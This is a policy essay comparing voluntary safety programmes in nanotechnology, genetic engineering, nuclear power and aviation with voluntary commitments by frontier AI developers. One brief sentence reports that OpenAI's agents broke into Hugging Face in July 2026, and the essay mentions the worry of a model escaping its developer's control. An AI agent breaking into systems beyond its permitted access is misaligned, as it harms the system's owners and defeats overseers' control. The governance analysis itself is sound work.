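Safety data goes out of date faster in frontier AI than it did in nanotechnology. Many of the materials EPA asked about stayed on the market while the agency deliberated, and data that companies submitted in 2008 still helped it decide in 2017 which firms to exempt. A safety report on a model from 2023 would be of little use for judging a model released in 2026. Nanotechnology had seemed fast as well, and Abbott and colleagues gave its "remarkable pace" as one reason it was hard to regulate.

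The lesson about delay is stronger for AI. Running the NMSP first may have delayed EPA by about three years. A three-year delay after the White House commitments of July 2023 would last until July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The speed of AI development is also a problem for binding rules. If a rule defined dangerous models in as much detail as EPA's test for telling nanomaterials apart, the definition could be out of date before it took effect. A duty to report or to assess risks would stay relevant longer than a numerical limit.

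### Slow poisoning and sudden damage

The main worry about today's nanomaterials is that people who breathe them in or absorb them through the skin will become ill after months or years of exposure. The worries about AI include criminals using a model to build a weapon and a model escaping its developer's control.

Average compliance is a reasonable measure of safety for nanomaterials, because most workers are better protected if most nanotube factories filter their air. But if nine out of ten AI developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, an attacker can still try the tenth. A voluntary scheme that most companies follow could therefore succeed for nanomaterials and fail for AI.

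Some AI failures become visible within weeks or months, as the breaches of 2026 did, so an AI company with poor safeguards may discover the problem much sooner than a nanomaterial company with poor precautions would.

### Legal powers and foreign rivals

When nanomaterials arrived, EPA could regulate them under a chemicals law it already had. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual American approach, in which agencies adapt existing statutes to a new technology and voluntary programmes fill some of the gaps. EPA could delay a new type of nanotube until the manufacturer agreed to test it, but no federal agency had a similar power over a new AI model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies only one binding federal measure aimed specifically at frontier AI, an executive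 order that made companies share their safety test results with the government and that a later administration overturned.

The nanotechnology programmes had a stronger legal threat behind them than any federal AI programme has had, yet most companies still did not join. That should make us more pessimistic about voluntary commitments to the federal government. It applies less to companies that also have to obey European and state law.

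Foreign competition worried governments in both cases, but it did less harm in nanotechnology. Countries divided up safety tests through the OECD, and a toxicity study done in one country was useful in all the others. Vermeer suggests that international competition may be the greatest source of risk in AI. We can't learn much from the nanotechnology programmes about how companies would behave under that kind of pressure, because companies were asked to provide information and take precautions, not to give up a valuable product while their competitors kept selling theirs.

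### A ban on machines that did not exist

One group of nanotechnologists did try to rule out a dangerous product in advance, tiny machines that could copy themselves. These would be built using molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of making things molecule by molecule. In the worst case, known as "grey goo", the machines would escape and turn everything on Earth into more of themselves.

The Foresight Institute, which promoted molecular nanotechnology, helped organise a workshop on the problem in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The institute first published the resulting Foresight Guidelines on 14 June 2000, according to its *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Two months earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had alarmed many readers with a magazine article about self-replicating technologies. He later took part in a discussion of the draft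 guidelines.

The central rule in the Foresight Institute text was that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It also suggested ways to build safety into a machine:

- make it depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature;
- broadcast instructions to it from outside, so that it can't copy itself alone;
- encrypt any blueprint it carries, so that a copying error scrambles the whole design;
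- keep a record of every replication.

The drafters also considered incentives. Insurers could offer discounts to organisations that certified their compliance, and only organisations willing to regulate themselves would get access to the most advanced technology.

The Foresight guidelines were much closer in content to an AI safety framework than the NMSP was. They named a dangerous ability before anyone had built it, and prescribed safeguards. The drafters also worried about competitors, as AI developers do, and argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01% who ignored it. A later version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), added that restricting research in democracies might not slow it elsewhere, and mentioned China's large research programme. Anthropic used similar reasoning to justify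 dropping its pledge to pause.

We can still learn very little from the Guidelines about whether such a rule can hold, because nobody was able to break it. Lewis (2009) wrote that self-replicating nanotechnology was "not an existing technology" and was probably decades away. None of the research planned for the next decade or so depended on rules to stop replicators from escaping.

Developers also had little reason to want the autonomous replicators that the Guidelines prohibited, so a company could promise never to build one and lose nothing. Drexler (2004) argued in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that do not copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. By 2006 the Guidelines also described autonomous replicators as unnecessary.

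AI developers are in a different position because a model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to a company that wants to fix them but dangerous if an attacker uses it. A developer that holds the model back gives up sales, and a rival may release something similar. To learn whether a voluntary rule can survive competition, we would need a case where companies could build a dangerous product, expected to profit from it, and feared that a rival would build it first.

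Even without those pressures, it was hard to win support for the Guidelines. Jacobstein wrote that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". His version included a scale from 0 to 5 for organisations to score their own compliance.

Genetic engineering, the model for the Guidelines, provided a better test. In the early 1970s scientists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe could cause cancer. Scientists agreed to stop certain experiments that they were able to do. According to Vermeer, academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed that the work could resume with restrictions.

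Voluntary restraint is possible even when people have something to lose by it. But Vermeer attributes the success to a small community of researchers who shared norms and faced a narrow technical risk. The norms around editing human embryos were weaker. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. His work broke Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known about it and not stopped him. Vermeer also notes that when an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of its signatories carried on.

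### Did nanotechnology get it right?

Some people who worked on nanotechnology remember it as a success. In 2023, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in *Nature Nanotechnology* and The Conversation for applying its lessons to AI. Maynard had co-chaired the US government's working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology and been chief science adviser to the Wilson Center's nanotechnology project.

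Maynard and Dudley write that people in nanotechnology expected trouble because the public had turned against genetically modified crops, campaigners were disputing the claim that nanotechnology was safe, and environmental extremists had bombed researchers. The US government responded by bringing a wide range of people into the discussion, including teachers, activists and scholars from other fields, and a 2003 law made this broad participation part of national policy. Maynard and Dudley credit the approach with producing partnerships, agreed standards and cooperation through the OECD, which they say laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive.

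Maynard and Dudley thought AI policy, unlike nanotechnology policy, was drawing on too narrow a group of people. The White House was consulting chief executives, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. Maynard and Dudley argued that people who don't understand a technology's details can often understand its implications very well, and recommended involving them "early and often". Their complaint still seems fair, since the White House accord on AI in September 2026 was an agreement between the president and the heads of six companies.

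Maynard and Dudley call nanotechnology a success, while Abbott and colleagues found little to praise, because they measured different things. Abbott and colleagues asked whether voluntary programmes changed what companies did, and Maynard and Dudley asked whether the technology developed responsibly and kept the public's trust. The answers can differ because a field could hold excellent public meetings without knowing what its factories were releasing.

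It's also hard to tell how much the engagement achieved. Nanotechnology had no famous accident, and the public may have lost interest. Rafols and colleagues approved of early engagement but doubted that it could steer nanomaterials, because the companies that bought the materials made so many of the decisions later. The difference in industry structure helps Maynard and Dudley's case, because a handful of AI developers make choices that affect everyone who uses their models. Public involvement at that stage could have more influence than it had over nanotubes, but only if the developers let it change their decisions.

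### What nuclear power and aviation had

Aviation and nuclear power offer more encouraging examples. In the Oxford study *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons from these industries and concluded that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI. They chose industries in which groups of companies had helped to improve safety, so their sample leans towards success, as the nanotechnology record leans towards failure.

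The most impressive of these schemes is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up in 1979 after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Experts from INPO and from other power companies inspect every US plant about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They grade the plant, and the chief executive hears the criticism in person. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the head of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the country has not had another accident like Three Mile Island.

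INPO can't take all the credit for that, since the NRC was regulating the same plants. But it clearly monitored companies and attached consequences to poor performance, which none of the eleven nanotechnology mechanisms did. Its reports are confidential, so a voluntary check can apparently work without public disclosure if the people who see the results have power over the company.

Most of the conditions in this table come from *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), the slides for a talk by James Ellis, who used to run INPO. He spoke about why other industries have found INPO hard to copy.

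| Condition | US nuclear power after 1979 | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared crisis | Three Mile Island threatened the whole industry | Several breaches, but most development continued |
| Limited competition | Utilities served separate regions | Direct competition at home and abroad |
| Similar technology | Reactors were nearly identical | Broadly similar methods, with important details secret |
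| Few trade secrets | Plants could share what they learned | Model weights and training methods are among the main assets |
| A cost for poor safety | Low grades affected insurance rates | Public grades, with no known effect on insurance |
| A regulator behind the scheme | The NRC's rules were mandatory | EU and state rules, but no federal equivalent |

AI meets few of these conditions. The first may be the most important, because nuclear companies believed that one bad accident could ruin them all. The title of Rees's study of INPO's surprising success, *Hostages of Each Other*, reflects this belief. The law also gave operators a financial reason to watch each other, because, as a post on the blog aashishreddy explains, they all had to help pay for a major accident at anyone's plant.

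AI developers suffer for each other's failures only to some extent. The FTC's investigation covers the whole industry, even though OpenAI's breaches attracted the most attention. But when a developer pauses after an accident, rivals can win its customers. A utility in Georgia could not win the customers of a Pennsylvania utility whose reactor had failed.

Even with these advantages, INPO needed time and pressure. Some members challenged it during its first five years, after which senior executives gave it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The voluntary scheme worked for decades, but it is now attracting few newcomers. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are start-ups with novel designs. They did not go through Three Mile Island and don't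 share the conditions INPO grew out of. Most are years away from running a plant, so they may yet join.

Nanotechnology met even fewer of the conditions for a successful voluntary programme than AI does. It had no shared crisis, its products had little in common, and its companies were hard to find. We should therefore have expected its voluntary programmes to do badly, and their failure doesn't prove that every voluntary programme will fail.

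Aviation has a similar history of cooperation. Gizmodo published an argument that AI companies should copy the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, through which the industry and government study safety data together, instead of each company waiting to learn from its own mistakes. Airlines compete, so competition alone doesn't rule out such cooperation. But air safety also relies on law. The AI Evaluation Ecosystem cites civil aviation's compulsory reporting of safety incidents. When a US commission considered a body like INPO for oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

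Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none was a perfect fit. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks nuclear controls are a sensible model. If it poses little risk, private bodies could run it much as they run the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering may be the better guide. Frontier AI currently resembles both nuclear technology and encryption, because a leading model costs a great deal to train but is as easy to copy as encryption software.

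### What can one case prove?

The eleven mechanisms that Abbott and colleagues reviewed provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. They dealt with the same technology in the same few years, often with the same companies, and a small group of scholars wrote much of the analysis. If something peculiar to nanotechnology made companies reluctant to join, it would have affected most of the programmes at once. The poor turnouts in Britain and Denmark make it less likely that the design of the EPA's programme caused its low participation, but they don't rule out an explanation that applies to nanomaterials everywhere.

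There is also no known nanomaterial disaster. This could mean that voluntary measures, together with the binding rules that did exist, were good enough. It could mean that the materials on sale were never very dangerous. Or people may have become ill without anyone linking the illness to nanomaterials.

Voluntary programmes are unlikely to have prevented a disaster, because few companies took part and almost nobody checked on them. Companies may have been careful for other reasons, such as ordinary workplace safety rules or fear of lawsuits. It is more plausible that the hazard was modest, at least for most materials. But EPA received too few toxicity studies to confirm this, and a disease that develops slowly might not have shown up yet.

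The absence of a disaster so far can be very weak evidence of safety. Suppose we think it equally likely that nanomaterials are mostly harmless and that some of them cause a serious disease after 30 years. If they are mostly harmless, the chance of seeing no disaster by now might be 99%. If some cause the disease, it might still be 90%, because most cases would not have appeared yet. Seeing no disaster should then raise our probability that they are mostly harmless from 50% to 99/(99 + 90), or about 52%. These numbers are invented, but the probability will change just as little whenever both hypotheses make the absence of a disaster about equally likely.

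For the same reason, supporters of voluntary AI commitments can't cite nanotechnology as proof that such commitments keep people safe, and critics can't cite it as proof that they lead to catastrophe. Long-term studies of exposed workers could help to distinguish between the explanations for this silence, but they would be difficult because people who handled nanomaterials often handled other hazardous substances too, and few governments kept a record of who was making what.
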